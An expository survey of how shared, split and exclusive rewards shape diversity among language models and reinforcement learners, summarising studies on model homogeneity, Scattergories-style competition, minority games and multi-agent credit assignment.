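The researchers first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between two models when both scored higher on general benchmarks. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of this result.

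Correlation limits what a group gains from having more members. If each model's unexplained behaviour has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between models is $\rho$, the average over $N$ models has variance

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2.$$

Adding models reduces the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimate the second term at 0.010 and the variance of a single model at 0.021, so even an unlimited number of such models would only reduce the variance by about half.

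In simulated markets, they then replaced random traders with copies of one model. The price followed the asset's true value more closely as the number of copies rose, for all three models they tried. The result reversed when every agent received the same eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The average pricing error was then five to seven times as large with only language models trading as with only random traders. However, the comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower value, so part of this error comes from following instructions and is not evidence that the agents would make the same mistake independently.

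The first result matters more for split rewards. Ross and colleagues' data suggest that two highly capable models may make similar choices even when they come from different companies, so an owner who chooses another company's model may still have to share the reward. Trading decisions are only a rough guide to behavior under a split reward, which would give the agents a reason to differ.

### When the winners share a fixed reward

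In *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, Li, VanDeemen and Savit had the minority share a fixed sum instead of receiving a point each, so players gained more from being in a smaller minority. The variance per player still followed almost the same curve as under the one-point rule, with its minimum at the same ratio of histories to players, which they put at about 0.35. Several other payoff rules gave the same result.

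To benefit from small minorities, the players would have to take turns winning, with most accepting a loss in each round. Players who always use the strategy with the best record don't learn to do this. Sharing the reward changed behavior only in groups with very short memories, which crowded more. When each win earns one point, a player's two strategies are often tied, and the player chooses between them at random. When the reward depends on the number of winners, exact ties are rare, so the group loses this source of randomness.

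Memory therefore affects crowding whether or not the winners share. But the majority still receives nothing in Li and colleagues' game, whereas under a full split reward the more popular answer can be the correct one. The formula for $f^*$ also applies in that case. If A and B are equally likely to be correct, agents on the two sides expect the same reward when their numbers are equal, which is when $D(f)=0$. The stronger model's advantage, as a fraction of an equal share of the reward, is then

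$$(2q-1+2\varepsilon)\,\frac{D}{1-D^2}.$$

In the example with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $q=0.8$, the advantage also ends at a share of 0.25, but it fades gradually instead of suddenly becoming a large loss. The table assumes that the stronger agents herd.

| Stronger agents per 100 | On A and on B | Minority game: stronger and weaker agents' chance of winning | Split reward: stronger and weaker agents' expected reward, as a percentage of an equal share |
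|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 and 44 | 80% and 40% | 109 and 99 |
| 25 | 50 and 50 | About 50% each | 100 and 100 |
| 50 | 40 and 60 | 20% and 60% | 92 and 108 |
| 75 | 30 and 70 | 20% and 60% | 90 and 129 |

If one answer were more likely to be correct than the other, an even split would no longer equalize the rewards, so $f^*$ would change.

The harm to the group from an uneven split depends much more on the threshold. In the minority game, a split of 30 and 70 agents produces 20 fewer winners than an even one. Under a split reward with two answers, the same split does the group no harm, since both answers are covered unless all the agents choose the same one.

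Crowding wastes more of the total reward when there are many options. Polenakis and colleagues describe the Kolkata restaurant problem, in which $N$ people choose among $N$ restaurants and the reward is exclusive, so a restaurant serves its customer only if nobody else comes. If a large group chooses at random, only about 37 percent of people eat. About 63 percent of the restaurants have at least one visitor, so the same choices would collect 63 percent of the total value if visitors split the reward. If everyone reacted to last week's crowds in the same way, they could all end up at one restaurant and split only $1/N$ of the total value.

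## Word games that reward unique answers

In the word game Scattergories, players get a letter and a category, and each writes an answer. For C and countries, "Canada" is valid. A player scores only if the answer is valid and nobody else gives it, so the reward is exclusive. Unlike in the minority game, a rare choice earns nothing if it is invalid.

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) uses the game to study people who compete with the help of AI models. Earlier studies had found that people who use the same AI tools produce similar work, but Raghavan argues that competition makes work more varied, because a writer or designer earns less from something that rivals also offer.

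### A fixed ranking of answers

In Raghavan's model, each of $n$ players submits one answer. If answer $k$ has value $d_k$ and $C_k$ players give it, each of them receives

$$\frac{d_k}{s(C_k)},$$

where $s$ is an increasing function and $s(1)=1$, so a player who is alone on an answer receives its full value. With $s(x)=x$, players who give the same answer split its value equally. More generally, Raghavan uses $s(x)=x^\gamma$, where a higher $\gamma$ means a larger penalty for agreeing. If $\gamma$ is 2, two players who agree receive a quarter of the value each. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, this becomes the exclusive reward.

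The players all use the same language model, which ranks the possible answers from most to least likely. Raghavan assumes that players can change how random the model's answers are but not how it ranks them, so a player can choose any probabilities that never make a lower-ranked answer more likely than a higher-ranked one.

This can force players to give bad answers. Suppose the model's first and third answers are each worth 1 and its second is worth 0. A player who sometimes wants to give the third answer must give the second at least as often. The last two answers are then no better than two answers worth 0.5 each. Raghavan proves that replacing the values with averages in this way changes neither the symmetric equilibrium nor the best strategy that all players could share.

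### More competition, more diversity

Suppose two players share a model whose first answer is worth 3 and whose second is worth 2. A player with no rival would always give the first. If both do that under an equal split, each receives 1.5 and could earn more by sometimes giving the second. At the symmetric equilibrium, each gives the first answer with probability 0.8, which raises coverage from 3 to 3.6. The best shared strategy is to give it with probability 0.6, which would raise coverage to 3.8.

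The fixed ranking also limits what the players could achieve with assigned roles, because neither can give the second answer more than half the time. At best, one player always gives the first answer while the other flips a coin to choose between the two answers, for an expected coverage of 4. If they could choose their answers freely, each could give a different one, and coverage would be 5.

Raghavan proves that the equilibrium becomes more diverse as either the number of players or $\gamma$ increases. One strategy is more diverse than another if, for every $k$, its $k$ most likely answers have a smaller total probability. If another player joined and nobody changed strategy, crowding would reduce the payoff of popular answers more than that of rare ones, so players would shift towards the rare ones.

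The equilibrium is still never more diverse than the strategy that would be best for the group, and it is usually less diverse, as with Kitcher's chemists. The exclusive reward removes this gap, as it does in Collet and Korman's dispersal game. By Vetta's theorem, an equal split again loses at most half of the best possible coverage.

In a very large group, an equal split again makes the probabilities proportional to the values, so they are 0.6 and 0.4 in the example. If $\gamma$ is 2, they are about 0.55 and 0.45. The best shared strategy approaches an even spread as the group grows, because the group loses value only if nobody gives one of the answers.

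### Choosing a temperature

Most language models have a setting called temperature that controls how random their output is. A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and gives every possible next token a score $\ell$. At temperature $\tau$, it picks each token with a probability proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$. At a temperature of zero it always picks the token with the highest score. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order, much as Raghavan assumes. (The order can change for answers of several tokens, because the model picks them one at a time.)

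Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first two are valid and worth 1 each, and the third is invalid. The table shows what happens if two players use this model at the same temperature and split the reward when they agree.

| Temperature | Invalid answers | Both give the same valid answer | Expected reward per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.500 |
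| 0.5 | 2% | 83% | 0.567 |
| 1 | 10% | 53% | 0.635 |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 0.627 |
| Extremely high | 33% | 22% | 0.556 |

A player with no rival does best with a temperature of zero. Against a rival, some randomness helps the player avoid giving the same answer, but with too much, the harm from invalid answers outweighs that benefit.

Raghavan tested this trade-off with 25 questions, each pairing a letter with a category, and six small language models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini. A seventh model judged whether answers were valid. Raghavan collected 2,000 answers for each combination of model, temperature and question, and used them to calculate what players would earn in groups of up to 15. The standard prompt named the game and asked for a valid answer but didn't mention rivals, so the strategic choices came from Raghavan's calculations rather than from the models.

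Most of the results use an equal split. As predicted, the equilibrium temperature rose with the number of players and was no higher than the temperature that was best for the group. Players earned only slightly less than they could have at the best shared temperature. In some cases, such as four players using Phi-3.5, no single temperature was an equilibrium. Raghavan also counted "swordfish" and "sword fish" as different answers, which slightly understates how often players would give the same answer.

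### Why the best model can lose

With only one player, Llama 3.1 was the best of the six models. At a temperature of zero, 92 percent of its answers were valid, compared with 68 percent for Phi-3.5. But with enough players, they earned more when everyone used Phi-3.5 than when everyone used Llama 3.1. Both models gave more varied answers at high temperatures, but much of Llama's extra variety came from wrong answers. When players could choose between the two models, most chose Phi-3.5 once the group was large enough.

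Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive training on human preferences may have improved its first answer but made its other answers worse. He did not test this against a version of the model from before that training.

The model that is better for a single player can be the less used one in a large group. Suppose answer A is worth 3, B and C are worth 2 each, and D is worthless. One model ranks them A, D, B, C, and another ranks them B, C, A, D. A single player should use the first model, which gives an answer worth 3 instead of 2. In a large group with an equal split, three sevenths of the answers will be A, two sevenths B and two sevenths C. Players can't get B or C from the first model without giving D just as often, so at most three sevenths of them will use it.

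Weaker models can also keep some users. Llama 3.2 1B earned less than Llama 3.1 at every group size, but a few players still did best by choosing it when both were available. In every pairing of the six models, both had users once there were enough players.

Raghavan found a similar pattern with images. A customer describes an app icon, each player generates an image with one of four models, and the player whose image is closest to the real icon receives the whole reward. CogView4's images were closest on average, at a distance of 0.413, and PixArt-Sigma's were farthest, at 0.462. Even so, as the group grew to 20 players, they spread more evenly across the four models and their images became more varied. Even more variety would have served customers best, but the gain would have been very small.

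### How similar models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much variety models produce without being rewarded for it. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method designed to add variety, with a temperature of 2, but 61 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

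These scores make the responses look more alike than they are. Two metaphors about time share a topic and a format, so they score highly even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of responses expressing different ideas in answer to the same request had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8.

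Counting the ideas themselves still shows a lot of crowding. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and 80.5 percent of them compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so this doesn't show that models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

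*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compares models with people. On three standard creativity tasks, commercial models' answers were much more alike than people's, according to Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*.

### Rewarding people and models for being different

Ballestero and colleagues avoided having to score similarity by asking 12 questions with short answers, such as a city or a colour, and checking whether the answers matched exactly. They tested plain requests, requests that rewarded different answers, and requests that rewarded the same answer. The 301 human participants could win a $1 bonus, while the models were only told that there was a reward.

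| How often two participants agreed | Any valid answer | Reward for the same answer | Reward for different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

If every valid answer is worth the same, coverage is the number of different answers. Rewarding different answers raised the average per question from 19 to 30 among 50 people, and from about 5 to 13 among 50 replies from one model. The models varied widely. When rewarded for differing, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11 percent of the time, and copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 percent of the time.

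Some of the improvement may come from an instruction to think thoroughly, which was included in the prompts that offered a reward. When Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction to the version with no reward for matching or differing, agreement between copies of 14 of the models fell from 57 to 45 percent. With the reward for differing, it was 26 percent.

In their written reasoning, models rewarded for differing mostly discussed choosing obscure answers. This is sensible, but copies that reason the same way can choose the same obscure answer. When asked for a geometric shape, the models most often answered "triangle" if any answer would do and "pentagon" if they were rewarded for differing. "Pentagon" made up 20 percent of replies with that reward.

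Telling the models that they faced an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points. One reason may be that predicting a copy's choice is hardest when the copies need to differ. In an experiment on dividing up targets, Yuan and colleagues had copies predict each other's choices. The predictions were right more than 90 percent of the time when both copies had to choose the same target, but only about 30 percent when they had to choose different ones.

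### Ways to make copies differ

Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten models at the highest temperature each allowed. When the reward was for unique answers, copies agreed less often than at the default temperature, but still more often than people did. They also agreed less often when the reward was for giving the same answer, so a high temperature is a poor choice for agents that sometimes need to agree. The researchers left out three other models whose output became unintelligible at extreme temperatures, a more severe form of the invalid answers in Raghavan's experiment.

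Ballestero and colleagues also gave the models personas based on the human participants' age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. Copies of the same model with different personas agreed less often than copies without personas, but still more often than people did. Adding personas to agents that ran different models brought no further improvement.

Drawing from a long list worked much better. Fourteen of the models each listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random. Copies of the same model agreed 12 percent of the time, and different models agreed 3 percent of the time, about as rarely as people rewarded for differing. So the models knew plenty of valid answers, but copies drawing evenly from the same full list would have agreed only about 2 percent of the time. A random-number tool, like the one in Foster's experiment, could bring them closer to that rate.

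The effect of rewording a request is less certain. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to a plain request for a metaphor, on 12 topics. One was an instruction to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. Among responses that could be classified by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 percent under the most effective rewordings. The number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

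### Copies that know they face copies

Newer models can do much better in some two-player games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other player was the same model. The players could not communicate and played each game once. Each model saw a table of payoffs and gave a probability for every option, so it didn't have to choose at random itself.

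A score of 0 meant that the players earned as much together as at the worst symmetric equilibrium. The best possible result scored 1 and the worst scored −1. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. Yuan and colleagues proved that copies that give the same probabilities for $k$ options choose different ones at most $1-1/k$ of the time, which is the rate at the symmetric equilibrium. The copies therefore can't score above 0, and they score −1 if both are certain to choose the same option.

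Anti-coordination games were the hardest for the 11 smaller open models, several of which scored below −0.5. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also did far better than most of the open models.

Scores this high suggest that the copies had some way to take different roles. Sinishaw and colleagues write that no player number was available to break the tie, but they also describe querying the copies as Players 1 and 2. If the prompts showed these labels, or if the payoff table revealed which player was which, a model could have used that information to assign the options. Yuan and colleagues found that labels alone didn't help copies divide up targets, so the better models here may have worked out how to use them on their own.

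The results for larger groups are less encouraging. Sinishaw and colleagues left GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash out of these games because of the cost. In games with four to six players, two options and a resource that lost value as more players used it, at least eight of the 11 open models scored below 0. The two best models scored about 0.5 with two options but slightly below 0 with three.

### Whether markets will make models more diverse

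Raghavan expects competition to prevent AI from making people's work more uniform for long. Businesses will look for models that give them something their rivals don't have, and developers will gain by building such models. The similarity Jiang and colleagues measured is not strong evidence against this, because nothing in their experiment rewarded variety. Raghavan's theory predicts similar answers where people don't compete. Teachers, for example, lose nothing if other teachers set the same homework, unless somebody publishes the solutions.

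The poor performance of copies in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment isn't a direct test either. Raghavan expects variety to come mainly from people choosing different models, and using different models reduced agreement in the experiment from 27 to 8 percent.

Those figures also allow a rough estimate of a business's gain from switching models. Suppose two businesses use the same model, all its answers are valid, and each answer is worth 1. Under an equal split, each earns $1-0.27/2$, or 0.865 on average. If one switches to a different model whose answers are valid with probability $v$, it earns about $0.96v$. Switching therefore raises its earnings only if more than 90 percent of the new model's answers are valid. Under the exclusive reward, the threshold is 79 percent. Phi-3.5's 68 percent is below both thresholds, although the incentive to switch would be stronger with more rivals.

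Businesses can also gain from differing even when they don't split a reward. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two employers whose AI agents screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent reads either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both agents read the same type of document, they make the same mistakes, and 69 percent of each employer's hires are highly productive. This rises to 73 percent if one agent reads CVs and the other reads cover letters.

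However, buyers can choose only from the models that developers build. In Raghavan's experiments, players chose among existing models, and nobody had to decide whether training a more distinctive one would be worth the cost. Different models already give many of the same answers, as the river metaphors show, and Ross and colleagues' trading study suggests that this overlap may grow as models improve. A business also has to know which models its rivals use, and most benchmarks test each model alone. Raghavan proposes testing models against each other, which would show buyers when a less accurate model is more useful.

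Businesses may be able to get more variety from one model than Raghavan assumes. To test his assumption of a fixed ranking, he ran each of his six models with 11 prompts and three temperatures. The rankings changed so little that a standard clustering method grouped all results correctly by model, even though some prompts asked for answers nobody else would think of. He notes, however, that more elaborate prompts, with personal details or many examples, might have a larger effect. The models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment often changed their most common answer when the prompt offered a reward for matching or differing. But if every business used the same prompt, their agents could all switch to the same new answer, as many did with "pentagon".

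The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Raghavan's prediction. Competition can make AI-assisted work more varied if businesses deliberately use different models or draw at random from long lists of answers. But they can't yet rely on copies of one model to give different answers just because the prompt mentions a reward for doing so.

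## Reinforcement learners that share what they find

A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favours those that have brought the highest rewards. It learns an action's value only by taking it, so it has to give up some reward from familiar actions to explore unfamiliar ones.

In the simple theory of split rewards, agents know in advance how likely each answer is to be correct, but reinforcement learners have to find out what the options are worth and may then have to share what they find.

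### Two learners and a distant reward

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, model two foraging animals as reinforcement learners on a line of sites. Both start at one end, where they can collect a reward of 1 on every step. The site at the other end, $d$ steps away, has a larger reward $R$, but a learner doesn't know this until it gets there. The sites in between have no reward. Neither reward runs out, and two learners at the same site split its reward equally.

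Each learner has a fixed exploration rate $\varepsilon$. At each step, it moves to a random neighbouring site with probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it moves towards the best reward it has found, or stays there if it has already arrived. A learner with a rate of zero never leaves the near reward. A higher rate gets it to the distant reward sooner, but also makes it wander away more often. A lone learner therefore does best with either a rate of zero or an intermediate one, depending on whether $R$ is large enough to justify the journey.

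With two learners, choosing an exploration rate becomes a game. Wolfe and Plotkin calculated its equilibria for values of $R$ from 2.1 to 20 and distances from 1 to 30. Later rewards count for slightly less, so a steady reward of 1 adds up to 1,000, 5,000 or 100,000, depending on how patient the learners are.

If the distant reward is small and far away, both learners stay at the near one. If it is large and relatively close, both explore. In between, the learners anti-coordinate, meaning one explores while the other stays. In a narrow range, joint exploration and anti-coordination are both equilibria.

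### Why both stay or both explore

Both learners may stay even when the pair would earn more if one of them left. Suppose one learner explores while the other stays. Let $L$ be the number of steps the explorer spends away from the near reward and $\beta$ the number it spends at the distant one, with later steps counting for less. The explorer gains $R\beta$ but loses $L/2$, its half of the near reward while it is away. The other learner collects that half, so the pair gains $R\beta$.

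For example, if $R$ is 3, $\beta$ is 100 and $L$ is 800, the explorer gains 300 and loses 400, so it would do better to stay, even though its exploration would earn the pair an extra 300. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that it is an equilibrium for both learners to stay exactly when $R$ is at most half the value at which a lone learner would start to explore.

If both learners explore, each may have no reason to stop, even though the total reward would rise if one did. The learner that stopped would give up its share of the distant reward, and most of the benefit would go to the other, which would no longer have to share. While both explore, they also leave the near reward uncollected much of the time.

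The table shows the outcomes when the distant reward is 2.1, the distance is four steps, and a steady reward of 1 adds up to 5,000.

| Behaviour | Exploration rates | Total reward | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 0 and 0 | 5,000 | No |
| Both explore | 0.28 and 0.28 | 9,357 | Yes |
| One explores, one stays | 0.30 and 0 | 11,082 | Yes |
| Both explore until one finds the distant reward, then the other stays | 0.36 each, then 0 for the other | 11,362 | Yes, if discoveries are signalled |

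Wolfe and Plotkin also let each learner adjust its rate in small steps, always in the direction that increased its own reward. From 83 percent of starting points, both ended up exploring. In this example, both would have done better under anti-coordination. The explorer would have earned about 6,400 and the other about 4,700, compared with 4,679 each when both explore.

With the least patient learners, 48 percent of cases had an equilibrium with a lower total reward than another outcome the learners could reach by small steps. With the most patient of the three types, 15 percent did. The better outcome would have benefited both learners in only about 2 percent of these cases or fewer. In the rest, one learner would have had to accept less.

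### Announcing a discovery

In another version, the first learner to reach the distant reward sends a signal, and the other then switches to a second exploration rate. The signal does not indicate the size of the reward. In the example, the only equilibrium is for both learners to explore until one finds the distant reward, after which the other stays at the near one. This raises the total by 21 percent compared with both exploring throughout. It is also better than fixed roles, because either learner can make the discovery.

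Wolfe and Plotkin tested the signal in 925 cases where the worst equilibrium had both learners exploring, although another outcome would have earned more. The signal removed that equilibrium in only 149 of them. It can't help when both learners stay, because neither finds anything to announce.

The learners in this model cannot lie, but they would benefit from doing so. In the example, a learner that falsely announced a discovery at the start would make its rival stay at the near reward for good. It could then explore alone and earn about 6,400, compared with 5,681 if both signalled honestly. Wolfe and Plotkin leave open whether evolution would favour signalling.

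The model has only two learners, and each explores at a constant rate unless it receives a signal. A simpler version with two sites and no line between them produced the same kinds of outcome in the one case Wolfe and Plotkin examined, so the problem probably doesn't depend on the layout.

### Do learners reach the proportional division?

*Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies more than two learners and removes the cost of travel. In each round, $N$ players each choose one of several options with unknown average rewards, and players who choose the same option share its reward equally on average. Each player sees its own reward and the total reward of the option it chose.

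If the players knew the averages, the number choosing option $k$ at equilibrium would be

$$m_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\mu_k}{z} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the option's average reward and the brackets mean rounding down. The value $z$ is the highest share at which there is room for all $N$ players. The numbers are therefore roughly proportional to the rewards, as under any split reward with a large group.

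Suppose three players choose among options worth 1, 0.4 and 0.2. Then $z$ is 0.4, so two players choose the first option and one chooses the second. Together they earn 1.4, although they could earn 1.6 if each chose a different option.

Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns to reach this division. Each player estimates the average rewards, calculates the equilibrium they imply, and rotates through the equilibrium's $N$ places. It uses half of its rounds for the lowest-reward place to test other options, if any of them might still be better. Each player starts the rotation at a different point, so they fill all the places without communicating.

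If everyone uses the algorithm, the expected number of rounds spent away from equilibrium grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. A player that used a different strategy could gain only a similarly small amount. In simulations with eight players and 25 options, where the players had to work out how many others there were, 14 percent of 500,000 rounds were away from equilibrium, and the percentage was still falling at the end.

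These learners reach the proportional division because their algorithm calculates it. An earlier experiment on the El Farol bar problem shows that simpler learners can also reach it when all the options are equally good, but the result can be very bad for the group.

### The credit problem in teams

When a team of learners works towards a common goal, its designer can choose what reward each learner receives. Giving every learner the team's total is the obvious choice, but it leads to the credit problem, where a learner has trouble telling whether the total went up because of its own action or somebody else's.

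Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, compared three rewards in a version of the El Farol problem. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors is worth

$$x e^{-x/6}$$

to the group, which is highest when $x$ is 6. Unlike a fixed reward, the amount to share shrinks when too many agents come. Each agent keeps an estimate of its reward for each night and increasingly favours the nights with the highest estimates.

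A common team reward gives every agent the total value of all seven nights. An equal split divides each night's value among its visitors. The marginal-contribution reward gives an agent the group's total minus what the total would have been without that agent. Wolpert and colleagues call this the "wonderful life" utility, after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

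| Reward | Group's total in a typical week after 2,000 weeks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3.25 | About 24 agents every night |
| Common team reward | 6.01 | Reaches the best result after 6,500 weeks |
| Marginal contribution | 13.05 | Reaches the best result more than 30 times as fast |

In the best result, six agents go on each of six nights, and the other 132 all go on the seventh. The seventh night is worthless, but the other six nights are as good as they can be.

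An equal split can't sustain this arrangement. An agent on the crowded night gets almost nothing, but would get 0.31 by joining six others on a good night. Agents therefore leave the crowded night until every night is equally overcrowded and each agent gets about 0.02. The seven nights are equally valuable, so this even spread is the proportional division, and it wastes about three quarters of the reward the group could have had.

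The marginal-contribution reward prevents this. A seventh visitor lowers the value of a good night from 2.21 to 2.18, so that agent receives a reward of −0.03. On the crowded night the agent receives almost exactly zero, so it stays there.

The common team reward ranks an agent's options in the same order as the marginal-contribution reward, because the two differ only by what the group would have earned without the agent, which the agent cannot affect if the others don't react to its choice. But the common reward is much harder to learn from. An agent that leaves the crowded night to join five others raises the group's total by only 0.03, while the choices of the other 167 agents can change it by far more. The difference in learning speed was smaller when only one night had value, but learning from the common reward still took 1,250 weeks, at least four times as long as with the marginal-contribution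 reward.

### When marginal contribution becomes the exclusive reward

If the group's goal is coverage, the marginal-contribution reward is the exclusive reward, as Korman and Rodeh noted for the treasure hunt. Let $v_r$ be the value of site $r$, and let $W$ be the total value of all sites with at least one agent. Removing an agent from site $r$ changes $W$ only if no other agent is there, so its marginal contribution is

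$$W_{\text{with}} - W_{\text{without}} = \begin{cases} v_r & \text{if it is alone at the site,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If agents sometimes fail, the same argument applies to those that succeed, so an agent's marginal contribution is the value of the site if only that agent succeeds.

The total reward in Wolfe and Plotkin's model is also a form of coverage, because on every step the pair collects the reward of each site where at least one learner is present. A marginal-contribution reward would therefore pay a learner only when it was alone at a rewarding site. Two learners that both stayed would earn nothing, so either would gain by exploring. Both exploring would no longer be an equilibrium in the example either. If one of them stopped, the total would rise from 9,357 to about 10,900, and under this reward the whole increase would go to the learner that stopped. (This assumes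 that the learners still move by the same rule.)

Collet and Korman's proof that the exclusive reward is best applies to identical agents who share a strategy. When agents have different options, the exclusive reward isn't always better than an equal split. Suppose one agent can choose a site worth 10 or one worth 9, and another can choose the same site worth 10 or one worth 1. The total is highest, at 19, when the first agent takes the 9 and the second takes the 10. Under the exclusive reward, the first can end up on the 10 and the second on the 1, with neither gaining by switching. The second would get nothing by joining the first, and the first would lose by moving to the 9.

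Under an equal split, the second agent would join the first on the site worth 10 and get 5 instead of 1. The first, also left with 5, would then move to the site worth 9. The agents would therefore always end up with the best arrangement.

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, show a general trade-off between the coverage guaranteed at the best equilibrium and at the worst. They study rewards equal to a site's value multiplied by a factor that depends only on how many agents are there. If such a rule always makes the best arrangement an equilibrium, as the exclusive reward does, its worst equilibrium can have as little as half the best coverage. Other rules guarantee about 63 percent of the best coverage at every equilibrium, but sometimes even their best equilibrium achieves no more than that.

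Giving every agent the group's total doesn't avoid the trade-off, because its worst equilibrium can also have only half the best coverage. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a rule that guarantees 63 percent of the best coverage while keeping the best arrangement as an equilibrium. The rule requires an extra piece of information, roughly the value of the best uncovered site.

### Which team goals reward different behaviour

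Rewarding agents for their marginal contributions makes them spread out only if spreading out benefits the team. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, work out when it does. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One formula turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and another combines the scores into the team's reward. They compare the highest reward the team can get when all agents divide their effort in the same way with the highest it can get when each agent can divide its effort differently.

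Whether a team does better when its agents behave differently depends mainly on how a task's score changes when the same total effort comes from fewer agents. If the score rises, and the team always benefits from a higher score, then different behaviour is better unless the best shared plan is to put everyone on one task. If the score falls or stays the same, agents that behave identically can do just as well.

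A team rewarded for coverage gains when its agents behave differently, because each task needs only one agent. If a task needs every agent's effort, the team gains nothing from different behaviour, since all the agents have to work on the same task.

Amir and colleagues' comparison leaves out identical agents that choose at random. Four such agents, each picking one of four tasks, would cover 68 percent of the tasks on average, compared with 25 percent if they all made the same choice.

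In one experiment, Amir and colleagues trained two simulated agents to move towards two goals. They measured each agent's effort on a goal by how close the agent was to it. They tried nine combinations of formulas, with each formula using the lowest, average or highest value. They trained both a team that shared one neural network and a team with separate networks. Both agents in a team received the same reward.

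In one setup, each goal's score depended only on the closer agent, and the team's reward was the lower of the two scores. Agents that shared a network both headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks each went to a different goal. The advantage of separate networks was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.12 when the reward was the average of the two scores instead, although this varied a lot between runs. For the other seven combinations of scoring and reward rules, it was between −0.08 and 0.01.

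The theory correctly predicted which two combinations would favour different behaviour. The slightly negative results came from goals that required the agents to do the same thing, which separate networks took longer to learn. The advantage of separate networks disappeared when agents that shared a network could sense each other well enough to choose different goals.

### The costs of measuring contributions

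In simple cases, calculating an agent's marginal contribution takes less information than calculating a common team reward. In the El Farol experiment, an agent needs to know only the attendance on the night it chose, whereas the common reward depends on all seven nights. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) describes a similar advantage in data networks, where a common reward would require telling every router the throughput of the entire network at every step.

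Under the exclusive reward, an agent needs to know only whether any other agent found the same site. But this reward can be hard to learn from, because a valuable site with two agents yields no reward, just like a worthless one. If all the learners start by favouring the best site, they all receive nothing there and may conclude that it has no value.

An agent's contribution is harder to measure when agents react to each other, because removing its action from the calculation doesn't show what the others would have done without it. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer demonstrate this in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* with a version of the bar problem in which each leader has two followers who always go on the same night as the leader. The leader's marginal-contribution reward is calculated as if the followers would have made the same choices whatever the leader did. They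 chose the values of the nights so that leaders who maximised this reward would produce the worst result for the group.

The problem disappeared when each leader and its followers received a reward for their joint contribution. The researchers didn't have to know in advance who followed whom, because after 500 weeks a program grouped agents that tended to choose the same nights. The group's total then quickly rose to its maximum.

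Teams of language models often have a similar structure, since one model's output becomes part of the next model's input. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that act in a fixed order and receive a single reward. Giving every model that reward takes little compute, but random variation in the others obscures each model's effect. Rerunning the later models with a different earlier action isolates the effect, but each rerun requires evaluating the final result again. A separate network could learn to predict the team's reward instead, but the number of possible action combinations grows exponentially with team size.

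Deshmukh and colleagues' method uses the results the team already has to estimate how much each agent's action adds to the reward. It then samples how the later agents would have continued after different actions and uses the estimates to predict the result. This takes extra computation but no further evaluations. Compared with giving every model the same reward, the method reduced the reward lost during training by 61 percent on Python programming tasks. On science questions, it reduced this lost reward by 17 percent compared with the best alternative that didn't train a separate prediction network.

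The basic version of this method assumes that the agents' contributions add up, which fits coverage poorly. If two agents find the same site worth 1, the group gets 1, but their separate contributions add up to 2. Deshmukh and colleagues also tested a version that adds a correction for each pair of agents. It could represent coverage exactly for two agents but not for three. Subtracting 1 for each pair gives the right total when two agents find the site, but three agents form three pairs, so the total is 3 − 3 = 0 instead of 1.

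## Training a language model to find rare correct solutions

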